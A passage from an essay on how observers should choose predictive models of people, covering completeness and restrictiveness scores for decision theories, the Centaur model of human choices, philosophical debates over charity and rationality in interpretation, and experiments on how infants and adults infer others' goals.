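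Completeness depends on what the observer is trying to predict. The 2019 paper used the cognitive hierarchy model from the guessing game to predict a single option for each choice in games with three options for each player. In games with no plainly inferior option, the model was wrong 49 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong about 66 per cent of the time and the lookup table 41 per cent, so the model was 68 per cent complete. In games where one option was much the best against an opponent choosing at random, completeness rose to 97 per cent. But in a later study of similar games, the model had to predict the probability of every option and was scored by log-likelihood, and its completeness was only 44 per cent. It was fairly good at picking out the most popular option and much worse at predicting how many people would choose the others.

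### Would the theory also fit invented data?

Held-out testing protects against overfitting, but not against a theory that could have fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, point out that cross-validation tends to favour more flexible models as the data grow. With enough answers to every lottery, the lookup table, which contains no theory of choice, will predict better than any theory that isn't exactly right.

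They therefore proposed a companion measure, *restrictiveness*. To calculate it, a researcher generates many artificial patterns of behaviour, subject only to some minimal requirements, and fits the theory to each. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error on these patterns divided by the average error of a naive forecast. A theory scores 0 if it fits every pattern perfectly and 1 if it does no better than the naive forecast.

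For lotteries, a certainty equivalent had to lie between the two prizes and rise when a prize or its probability improved. In the version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* published in 2026, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang used the 25 Zurich lotteries with gains to test prospect theory and *disappointment aversion*, the theory that people especially dislike outcomes worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent. They also tested three models of play on 466 games.

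| Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lotteries* | | | |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| *Games* | | | |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Prospect theory's success on real lotteries now looks less remarkable, because it also removed 72 per cent of the naive forecast's error on invented answers. It would have scored well on any reasonable answers from the students. It scored even higher on their real answers, so it must capture something about people beyond a preference for better gambles. Disappointment aversion rules out more answers, but many of those are answers the students gave.

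The models of games do better on this test. They fit hardly any invented pattern of play, so even a completeness of 0.73 is good evidence that they capture a real regularity. In the *logit* models, a player chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's expected payoff and λ sets how sharply the player responds to differences in payoff. A logit level-1 player treats the opponent as choosing at random. Letting players reason beyond this level added almost nothing to completeness.

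The logit rule also corrects the noisy-chooser model, which made mistakes equally likely on bright and grey days. Taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by 1 on a grey morning and worse by 4 on a bright day. With λ set to 0.85, the model predicts that the colleague will take it with probability 0.7 on grey mornings and only about 0.03 on bright days. The corrected model has no more free parameters than the old one.

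Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to judge flexibility. Prospect theory has only three, yet it can fit most reasonable answers to lotteries with two outcomes. Its restrictiveness rises to 0.57 on lotteries with three outcomes and to 0.83 on lotteries with six. The parameters also differ in their effects. Adding γ, the curvature of the probability weighting, greatly improves completeness and lowers restrictiveness only slightly. Adding δ does roughly the opposite, improving completeness only slightly and greatly lowering restrictiveness.

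One objection is that nobody who knows the literature would hold prospect theory without some expectations about its parameters. Economists expect people to overweight small chances and to value money almost in proportion to its amount. Einsiedler counts these expectations as part of the theory. Instead of fitting the parameters to the students' answers, she draws them from a distribution based on earlier studies and averages the resulting errors.

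On the Zurich lotteries with gains, prospect theory keeps 66 per cent of its fitted completeness under this treatment and disappointment aversion keeps 3 per cent. Expected utility keeps 85 per cent, but it had little completeness to lose. The expected parameter values also exclude most of the behaviour that the formulas alone would allow. Prospect theory becomes about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. This seems to me the fairest of the tests of prospect theory, because it scores the predictions an economist could have made before seeing the students' choices. However, it depends on the earlier studies having used similar people and gambles.

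### How much error to accept

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang do not combine completeness and restrictiveness into one score, because how much accuracy to give up for a more restrictive theory depends on context and partly on taste. Dennett reached a similar conclusion from a set of pictures in *Real Patterns* (1991).

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, making five black squares with white gaps between them. Dennett calls this pattern *bar code*. The program then added random noise at a rate of 1, 10, 25, 33 or 50 per cent. The squares are obvious at 1 per cent and still visible at 25, but at 50 per cent the picture looks like pure noise.

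A complete description of a picture can list its 900 dots one by one, which takes 900 *bits*, or binary digits. Another way is to say "bar code" and then list the exceptions. According to information theory, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent, 730 at 25 per cent and the full 900 at 50 per cent. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Bar code is therefore a real pattern even in the picture where a quarter of the dots are wrong.

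Log-likelihood can also be expressed in bits. Dividing it by ln 2 and dropping the minus sign gives the number of bits needed to record what happened with the model's help. The ten mornings take 10 bits with the coin, the same as writing them out without a model. They take 8.8 bits with the noisy chooser and 20 with the near-ideal chooser, which is worse than having no model. Stating the model also takes bits, and the 1.2 bits saved by the noisy chooser won't cover much of a description, which also shows why ten mornings are too few.

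Suppose someone finds a more detailed pattern in a picture, which cuts the noise from 25 per cent to 20 and shortens the list of exceptions by about 80 bits. The extra detail is worth adding if it takes fewer than 80 bits to state. Otherwise, the cruder pattern gives the shorter description.

Dennett imagines two interpreters, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same data. Each treats some of the data as noise, but they accept different errors. One might prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with fewer. Their predictions will sometimes conflict, and then at least one will be wrong, but both can do much better than chance over time. Dennett sees no need for a further fact to settle which is right. He leaves the choice to the observer, on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds".

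Jones might say only that the colleague takes her umbrella on most grey mornings, and be wrong three mornings in ten. Brown might also keep track of the colleague's train timetable and the state of her hallway, and be wrong one morning in ten. If Jones only wants to know whether to bring a spare umbrella, Brown's extra work may not be worth it. But the choice of model isn't entirely free. A third interpreter who expected the colleague to take her umbrella only on bright days would do worse than a coin toss on both grey and bright mornings, and a preference for simplicity wouldn't justify that model.

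### A language model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, went further than Brown. They made their model, Centaur, by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contain over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, which range from gambling and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas. The team rewrote each experiment as plain text, with the instructions followed by what the participant saw and did. Given this text up to a particular choice, Centaur assigns a probability to each option.

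The main test used participants held out of the training data. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice, where lower is better, compared with 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave about 64 per cent probability to the choice a participant made, while the specialised models gave 57 per cent. That is a substantial improvement for a single model across so many experiments, but much of human choice remains unpredicted. We can't tell how much of the remainder is noise without an estimate of the best achievable score in each experiment.

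Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, since Centaur was trained on thousands of choices from the same tasks. The team therefore also tested it on new experiments. They changed the cover story of a known task from spaceships to magic carpets, gave participants three options where the training data had two, and used logic problems from outside the training data altogether. Centaur still predicted people's choices well, but these tests don't show how well it would predict them under every change of circumstances.

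Centaur is about as unrestrictive as a model can be, and its parameters don't explain why people choose as they do. Binz and colleagues suggest using it to improve simpler models, much as Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues used their lookup table. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people switch between counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. The team looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but this hypothesis did not. In many of them, participants had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Replacing the strict switch with a weighted average of the two rules gave an understandable model that predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

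Critics have mostly objected to the larger claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human decisions remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about treating this as a sign that it works like a human mind.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task instructions. They removed the instructions from some of the tasks, and in another condition replaced them with an order to always choose a particular option. People given that order would presumably obey it, so a model that understood the text should predict that option. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, and on some tasks it did so better than the specialised models. It generally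 did best with the original instructions, so it wasn't ignoring them completely.

One likely explanation is that a participant's earlier choices are a strong predictor of the next one. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task is about. A model that learns such habits can score well on held-out participants, because they have the same habits as the participants it was trained on. To test whether Centaur uses the instructions, an observer has to change them and compare its predictions with the choices of people who read the changed version.

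## Should an agent be read as rational or as it behaves?

The scores described so far measure how well a model matches what people do, whether or not what they do makes sense. Some philosophers think an observer should also prefer a model on which the agent makes sense, a preference they usually call *charity*. They disagree about what a charitable observer should try to increase, and some kinds of charity reduce accuracy more than others.

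### What charity favours

Davidson's answer is that an interpreter should find a speaker's beliefs mostly consistent with one another and, in the interpreter's own view, mostly true. He wrote of optimising agreement rather than maximising it, because nobody can count beliefs, and he allowed for errors that the interpreter can explain. He argued that a belief is about its subject only because of the speaker's other, related beliefs. The colleague could be wrong about whether it is raining, but if she also thought that rain was dry and rose from the ground, there would be little reason to say that her belief was about rain.

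Lewis's 1974 paper uses two principles for this. The Rationalization Principle concerns what Karl does, and the Principle of Charity concerns what he believes and wants. In brief, Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Elliott quotes a more exact version that Lewis suggested. A common inductive method should lead roughly to our beliefs from our lifetime of evidence, and roughly to Karl's beliefs from his. A common set of basic values should also yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. Karl can therefore be wrong about a great deal, provided that we would have been wrong too with his evidence.

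Suppose the colleague grew up in a town where the forecaster always exaggerated. When the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, M, applied to her history, might yield a credence of 0.3 in rain. With that credence she does better to leave the umbrella behind, so doing so satisfies the Rationalization Principle as well. When no model satisfies both principles, Lewis asks for the best compromise between them.

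Dennett's rule for making predictions from the intentional stance refers to the agent's circumstances rather than to what we would think. Stich (2011) quotes a formulation of the rule in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981. In this formulation, the beliefs a system ought to have depend on its perceptual capacities, epistemic needs and biography, and the desires it ought to have depend on its biological needs and the practicable ways of meeting them.

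More recently, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams has argued that the correct interpretation makes the agent as *reasonable* as possible, so that her evidence supports her beliefs and her reasons support her acts. Reasonable beliefs can be false when the evidence is misleading. Suppose the forecast is for a dry day, the sky is clear, the colleague leaves her umbrella at home, and at noon it pours. An interpreter who cared about reasonableness would say that she expected a dry day, while one who cared only about true beliefs would have some reason to say that she expected the rain and didn't mind getting wet.

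In 1973, Richard Grandy used a similar case against charity understood as truth. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher. If Paul means the man in the garden, what he said is true. But Paul has never seen that man, so we couldn't explain how he came to be right about him. It is much easier to understand how Paul could mistake a glass of water for a martini.

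Grandy therefore proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which we choose the interpretation that makes the relations among the agent's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar to ours as possible. This means attributing a false belief we can explain rather than a true one we can't. In Grandy's example, it also predicts Paul's behaviour better. If someone asks Paul to introduce her to the philosopher, he will walk over to the man drinking water rather than look in the garden.

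### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett's rule has trouble with ordinary mistakes. An agent who believed everything it ought to would believe all the consequences of its beliefs and never contradict itself. Dennett wrote that when a prediction based on this ideal fails, we first adjust the information or goals we ascribed to the agent, and only later question its rationality.

Stich thinks this misdescribes what people do. When a neighbourhood boy gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand, he assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that the boy thinks quarters are worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat him of 2 cents. An astronaut might send her craft into a spin because she miscalculated a setting by hand, or because she forgot to allow for an asteroid she could see through the window. We explain behaviour this way all the time, but an ideally rational agent could not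 make such mistakes.

Desires raise the same problem. Stich describes a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but still wants the bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it. Another man collects spiders, though he considers them neither valuable nor pretty, and spends his holiday looking for a rare one in the desert despite disliking heat. The first man's desire is irrational, and nobody would say that the second man ought to want the spider. An observer who ascribed only the desires that people ought to have would predict neither the purchase nor the holiday.

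Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* that when someone points out the boy's mistake, we expect him to be surprised, to blush and to hand over the missing coins. We expect this because we assume he thought he had given the right change and didn't mean to cheat, so we are still treating him as a rational agent. Dennett also doubted that the error need correspond to any exact belief. If the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter, he might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or that the lemonade costs 14. But he may never have thought any of these things, and he might get them all right if asked about each separately. In a later review of Dennett's work, Stich reports Dennett's general view that it is a philosopher's myth that every belief has a single precise content.

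Both of them could be right about the boy. Being bad at sums is a tendency, which he could have without holding a settled false belief about 25 and 12. Stich's own theory doesn't require beliefs to have precise contents either. On his account, when we say someone believes something, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it, and how similar it must be depends on the purpose of the conversation.

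A customer who stayed at the stand for the afternoon could test the rival explanations:

| Explanation | What the boy should do next |
|---|---|
| He is bad at sums | Make mistakes in both directions, with more of them at awkward prices and fewer when he has pencil and paper |
| He wants to cheat | Make mistakes in his own favour, mostly with customers who don't count their change |
| He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | Give 2 cents too little to everyone who pays with a quarter |

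If the first prediction comes true, descriptive accuracy supports Stich's description, even though it makes the boy less rational than the other two do. Dennett allowed that we predict lapses, such as a chess player forgetting about a knight once the queen moves. But he thought these predictions were loose hypotheses, and that anyone who supported them rigorously would end up recasting them as predictions from the design or physical stance. The stance matters little to an observer who just wants to know what the boy will do. It matters more to psychologists who study reasoning because, as Stich points out, they describe their subjects' errors in terms of beliefs and inferences.

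Some claimed errors are harder to believe than others. Stich compares two employees at a factory where there has been an explosion. Oscar's job was to stop dangerous operations, and his data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. An ideal reasoner would have believed the equation, but Oscar has an excellent excuse, because nobody could have derived it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the explosion. Otto had to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He claims that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would suspect that he was asleep or had some hidden motive.

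Stich explains this by saying that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We can easily imagine failing to derive Oscar's equation, but we can't imagine Otto's lapse. This seems right about the two cases, though it means we can describe only the minds we can imagine having. Stich accepts this consequence and says that we can't explain exotic and insane minds by belief and desire. An observer who cares about accuracy has less reason to accept that limit. If Otto and several of his workmates missed signals they had clearly seen, but only after ten hours on shift, a model of that pattern could predict the next failure however strange it seemed.

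### How much evidence does a mistake need?

The *soft line*, as Stich calls it, would let Dennett accommodate ordinary mistakes. The observer starts with an ideal agent, constructs variants with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and finds out which variant best predicts the person she is observing. Dennett considered a similar idea, in which a set T contains the steps by which an agent gets from one belief to another. An ideal agent's T contains every valid inference, while a real person's contains fewer, though it can't be empty if she is to have beliefs. On the soft line, the observer chooses T for its descriptive accuracy.

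Dennett was uneasy about this, and compared a theory of belief that permitted a fixed amount of error to a rule that a chess game is legal as long as it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. The comparison would be fair if the theory were meant to set the rules for belief. But someone who wants to predict how two six-year-olds will play chess needs to know how often they make illegal moves, and can record this without changing the rules.

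How reluctant should an observer be to conclude that someone has reasoned badly? Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, define rational thought and action as what conforms to the best standards currently available. They then distinguish five degrees of charity:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give the interpretation that they are irrational any special advantage in advance.
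3. Don't judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they violate the standards.
4. Judge people irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge people irrational.

They defend the third principle. An observer can't just label every failed prediction a lapse, so the principle is more demanding than it may look. But it allows her to conclude from ordinary evidence that people are irrational, which the fourth and fifth principles forbid.

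Thagard and Nisbett apply these principles to translation, inference and choice. On translation, they argue against Quine, who thought that a translator who makes a speaker contradict himself has probably translated badly. They cite a claim that the Nuer, a people of East Africa, identify swamp light with spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. They acknowledge that more fieldwork might reveal a better translation. The philosopher Hegel is a better example because many people know German. He wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at once, and the context makes clear that he meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misrepresent him.

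Their case about inference rests on experiments. In one, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two hospitals, one averaging 15 births a day and the other 45. Many thought that days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies were boys would be equally common at both. If boys and girls are equally likely, such days make up about 15 per cent of days at the smaller hospital but only about 7 per cent at the larger one. A model that treats the participants as good statisticians would predict that they pick the smaller hospital. A model in which they ignore a sample's size and judge it by how closely it resembles the whole population predicts the answer many gave.

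This second model meets Thagard and Nisbett's condition because it explains what the participants do instead of applying the correct rule. It predicts that someone who reasons this way will also ignore sample size when judging opinion polls and drug trials.

Their third principle may not need a separate commitment to charity. Merely calling the colleague irrational on the three mornings without her umbrella does not predict what she will do on the eleventh. A model in which she chooses sensibly, given some credences and utilities, makes predictions for every kind of morning. An observer who prefers predictive models will therefore often prefer the rational one, without assuming that people are rational. If the observer then notices that the colleague forgets her umbrella after working late, a model that includes this forgetfulness will predict better.

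This suggests keeping the intentional stance but dropping its assumption of rationality. The observer still explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and a decision rule, but she uses whichever rule predicts best and learns from it how rational people are. Stich argues for a "derationalized" relative of Dennett's theory, in which we understand others by comparing them with ourselves. A more permissive version allows any decision rule that predicts well, including rules we would never recognise in ourselves.

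Dennett also appealed to natural selection, which he thought would favour animals with mostly true beliefs and good ways of forming them. Stich replies that false beliefs can be more useful than true ones. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every food that looks similar will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it will do well if there is plenty else to eat. Thagard and Nisbett similarly doubt that hunting and gathering required much statistics. The evolutionary argument gives an observer some reason to expect sensible behaviour from an unfamiliar animal, but not to keep expecting it after the animal has behaved otherwise.

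### A starting guess, a tie-breaker or a condition

Whether charity conflicts with descriptive accuracy depends on the role of the assumption that an agent is rational. It could be a starting guess that evidence can overturn, a way of choosing between models that fit equally well, or a condition that anything must meet to have a mind at all.

A starting guess works like a Bayesian prior. Before the ten mornings, the observer may think the colleague is much more likely to be the near-ideal chooser, who takes her umbrella with probability 0.99, than the noisy chooser, who takes it with probability 0.7. The ten mornings are about 2,400 times as probable on the noisy model, so an observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the near-ideal chooser should now favour the noisy one by more than 2 to 1. After ten more mornings with the same split, the evidence from all twenty would favour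 the noisy chooser by nearly 6 million to 1. A strong guess can delay the right conclusion and make the observer's predictions worse in the meantime, but it rules that conclusion out only if the observer gave the noisy chooser a probability of zero.

As a tie-breaker, rationality matters only when two models fit equally well. Elliott discusses Williams's example of the *option-fatalist*, who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. An interpreter could read the colleague this way, as sure on Tuesday that she could only leave her umbrella and sure on Wednesday that she could only take it. Each act then trivially has the highest expected utility of any option she thinks she has, so nothing she does could conflict with the Rationalization Principle. Elliott argues that we can reject this reading because someone with a normal life and reasonable starting beliefs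 wouldn't come to believe such a thing.

Lewis later used his own principles of humanity for this, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. They create a presumption against a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, and count against desires with needlessly complicated content. One example of such a desire is to have a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and to have a life that lasts an even number of weeks if one was. A woman certain that she was born on a Tuesday would have reason to act the same way whether she had this desire or simply wanted a long life.

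In Elliott's reconstruction, the principles of fit come first, and the principle of humanity mainly chooses between interpretations that satisfy them equally well. Lewis's 1974 account instead described a compromise, in which a gain in charity could make up for a loss in rationalising the agent's behaviour. If two models predict the same behaviour in every circumstance, using a tie-breaker to choose between them can't make any prediction worse. But if they agree only about the behaviour observed so far, choosing the more reasonable one also means predicting what the agent will do next, and the observer should be prepared for that prediction to be wrong.

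The remaining possibility is that only rational agents have beliefs. If this means ideally rational, it conflicts severely with accuracy, because nobody is ideally rational. The observer would have to ascribe beliefs that predict the wrong acts, or conclude that Oscar and the boy have no beliefs. Some writers take Lewis to hold a similar view, that the correct interpretation makes an agent as rational as her evidence and behaviour allow. Elliott calls this reading of Lewis a myth and lists Williams among those who have repeated it.

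On Elliott's reading, Lewis thinks that some rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, because our concepts of them come from folk psychology. But folk psychology predicts only what Lewis called a "modicum" of rationality. People know that others forget things and can't work out every consequence of their beliefs. Elliott distinguishes the *ideal* standards we would like to meet from the *near-enough* standards that make us more rational than irrational overall. Only the near-enough standards help determine what someone believes.

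An agent can therefore fall short of ideal rationality and still behave just as folk psychology predicts. The boy's mistake is typical of a child. A person whose attitudes were abnormally connected to her evidence or behaviour would be irrational in a second way, by doing what folk psychology doesn't predict. If the standard were ideal rationality, every mistake would have to be abnormal in this way. An interpreter can also go wrong by finding too much reason in what someone does. If the colleague is simply forgetful, the best interpretation won't give her a subtle motive for each of the three missing umbrellas.

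Near-enough rationality has no exact threshold, so Dennett's worry about permitting *k* illegal moves might seem to return. Elliott would presumably answer that folk psychology isn't an exact theory and leaves many strange cases undecided. Under this version, the observer loses very little accuracy. If a creature's behaviour fits no model with even a little rationality, she can still use whatever model predicts it best, but she can't claim that the model describes the creature's beliefs.

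### What happens when the demands disagree?

Some proposals make accuracy and charity parts of a single criterion. One of the more explicit comes from June Ku, who wants to give an AI system goals based on what people would value if they made better decisions. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, assumes we have a complete causal model of an adult human brain. We then have to find the *decision algorithm* the brain implements, including the person's credences and utilities.

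The algorithm must mirror the brain's causal processes. Let T now stand for the rule by which one brain state leads to the next, D for the corresponding rule in the algorithm, and f for a translation from brain states into states of the algorithm. The translation has to satisfy

f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

for every brain state b. In other words, we can let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate first and then let the algorithm run, and we should arrive at the same decision. An algorithm in which the colleague weighs the chance of rain will fail this test if all that moves her is seeing the umbrella by the door.

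The algorithm should also compress well, giving a short description of how the brain moves from state to state. It should be ambitious, explaining as much as possible, because an algorithm that covered only a few simple habits might meet the other demands very well. The remaining demands are Ku's version of charity. The person's credences should be probabilistically coherent, and her decisions should serve her utilities, including her *higher-order* utilities about what to value and how to decide.

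The outline selects the algorithm that "best satisfies" these demands, but it doesn't state how much of one to give up for another, and the data can't settle this. Suppose a coherent algorithm takes 1,000 bits to describe a year of someone's decisions, and a rival takes 900 bits but involves a dozen incoherent credences. If each incoherence adds 5 bits, the rival's total is 960 and it is selected, but if each adds 10 bits, its total is 1,020 and the coherent algorithm is selected instead.

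The amount of data matters too. If the same dozen incoherences save 100 bits every year, the rival will have saved 1,000 bits after ten years, and a penalty of 10 bits each will no longer be enough to favor the coherent algorithm. A fixed penalty is therefore like a starting guess, which enough evidence will overturn. If the penalty grew with the data, we could keep choosing the coherent algorithm however badly it described the person. We could also use coherence only to break ties between algorithms that were equally good in other respects. These three methods could select algorithms that assign the same person different values, so anyone who applied Ku's criterion would have to choose a method.

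Ambition can also conflict with rationality, as in the case of the man with the chocolate allergy. An ambitious algorithm includes the craving among his utilities because it explains why he bought the bar. An algorithm that represents him as more rational might leave the craving out and treat it as a disturbance from elsewhere in the brain. Both could describe the purchase correctly, but only the first would imply that he wanted the chocolate.

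Ku corrects people's values in a separate stage. A person's *rational utility function* is the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of value. A commenter on the outline asks how anyone could identify these distortions, since what one person calls a bias another may call a taste. Ku answers that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria for what to value.

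The second stage gives a reason to remove charity from the first, since a charitable description might hide the conflict that the second stage should resolve. An observer could instead describe the man as accurately as possible, craving included, and then ask whether, by his own standards, he should give it up. But the correction has to start from utilities, and accuracy may not determine what they are. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that, for models based on behaviour alone, a preference for simplicity can't replace normative assumptions. Ku's criterion also includes the causal structure of the brain, but the observer would still have to work out from the man's brain whether he valued the craving or it got in his way.

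## Do people choose the most predictive model when they interpret each other?

Ku proposes a criterion for how an observer ought to choose a model. Psychologists have studied how people actually choose one, and their results matter here because Dennett and Lewis both start from everyday interpretation. If people expect one another to be rational, they may do so because the expectation predicts behavior well, or out of habit even though it predicts badly.

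### What infants expect

The expectation seems to start early. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues ran a *habituation* study for *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). In this kind of study, experimenters show infants similar events until they lose interest, then time how long they look at something new. Researchers usually treat longer looking as a sign that the infant expected something else.

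Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, describe an experiment in which one group watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The obstacle's size varied, but the circle always took close to the shortest path over it. A second group saw the same jumps with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw the circle reach the object with no obstacle present, either by jumping as before or by going straight there.

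The infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the jump, even though they had never seen the straight path. If they had only expected the circle to repeat the jump, the straight path should have surprised them more. They seem to have worked out where the circle was going and expected it to take the most efficient route in the new situation. The second group looked at both paths for equally long, perhaps because the circle had already been jumping for no obvious reason.

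Infants also seem to look for a reason behind an odd way of doing things. In a later experiment, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When they were given the box a week later, most of those who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own foreheads, while most of those who had seen her do it while holding a blanket around herself just used their hands.

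These results have less generous interpretations. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) note that some researchers attribute differences in looking time to perceptual preferences. Liu and Spelke (2017) suggest that infants may begin with simpler assumptions, for example that goal-directed things face their goals as they move across flat surfaces. The second group's results don't rule this out, because those infants may have got used to a circle that jumps.

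Even on the generous reading, the infants may not be ascribing beliefs or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), by the same research group, gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of mind. The group argues that infants start with explanations that mention only goals, which it calls *teleological*, and later extend them to include states of mind. If so, people expect efficiency before they have any models of minds to choose between.

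### Working backwards from a walk across campus

Adults do ascribe beliefs and desires. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled how they do it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

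Most people who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building, even though the Mexican truck never appears. The model reaches the same conclusion by *inverse planning*. It starts with an account of how a roughly rational agent gets from beliefs and desires to actions, and runs it backwards. (Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method in AI, infers an agent's utility function from its behaviour.)

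The forward account has three steps. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans a route to the food he values most, with a small cost for every step he walks. He chooses actions by the logit rule, so he makes occasional mistakes. Let S be the situation, P what he sees, B₀ and B₁ his beliefs before and after seeing it, D his desires and A his action. The observer then works backwards by

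Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S).

The first three factors are the planning, updating and seeing steps, and the last is what the observer thought likely beforehand.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the observer considers four possible sets of tastes and thinks them equally likely at the start:

| The student's tastes | Chance he looks behind the building | Chance he turns back from the Lebanese truck | Chance of both |
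|---|---|---|---|
| Korean best | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese best | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Mexican best, then Korean | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Mexican best, then Lebanese | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Before he sets off, the probability that he likes Mexican food best is 50 per cent. It rises to 63 per cent when he looks behind the building and to 80 per cent when he turns back. The third row accounts for 72 points of that 80 per cent. The full model covers many more combinations, including different initial beliefs about which truck is in the far spot.

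In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of this kind and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had initially thought was behind the building. In the second, 176 people were told the agent's preferences among three food carts and had to infer from his path where the carts were. The team compared the full model with three rivals. In one, the agent already knew where everything was, and in another, walking took him no effort. The third used no mental states and predicted people's ratings from cues such as whether the agent moved towards a truck. Correlations near 1 mean the predictions rise and fall with people's ratings, and correlations near 0 mean they are unrelated.

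| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, although the movement cues predicted ratings of belief about as well. The model's figure of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects its ability to distinguish seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the nearest truck or turning back from the far one. Ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues took the type into account, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to these ratings.

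All these correlations measure agreement with the observers, not whether the observers were right about the agent. In the first experiment they could not have been right or wrong, because the agent was a triangle on a screen and had no real preference among the trucks. The setting for how reliably the agent takes the best action also came from the observers' ratings, so it describes how rational they expected the agent to be. The corresponding setting in the logit models of games described how people actually played. To measure descriptive accuracy, the team would have had to film real people buying lunch and test whether observers could predict what those people did next.

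The team also left out five of the 78 scenarios they had created, because the agent in them behaved in ways no rational agent would. This made sense for testing a model of rational agents, but those were the scenarios in which observers would have had to choose between interpreting the agent as rational and describing what he did.

In the earlier study by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, people did revise a simple interpretation. The experimenters told sixteen observers that a mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path to some cheese, then showed them four runs. In one condition, the mouse always went first to an unmarked point in the middle of the box. After the first run, observers expected it to go straight to the cheese next time, but with each further run they grew more confident that it would go through the middle. As Dennett would have expected, they changed the goal they attributed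 to the mouse before questioning its rationality, and here the change also improved their predictions.

### When the agent doesn't know what is best

An observer who expects efficient behaviour should still consider what the agent knows. Johnson and Rips (2014), in *Predicting Behavior from the World*, found that people don't fully do this. In one experiment, Angie wants her shrub to have red flowers and can choose between three fertilisers, which have a 70, 50 and 10 per cent chance of working. Some participants read that she knew these figures, and others that she didn't. All the participants then rated how likely she was to choose each fertiliser.

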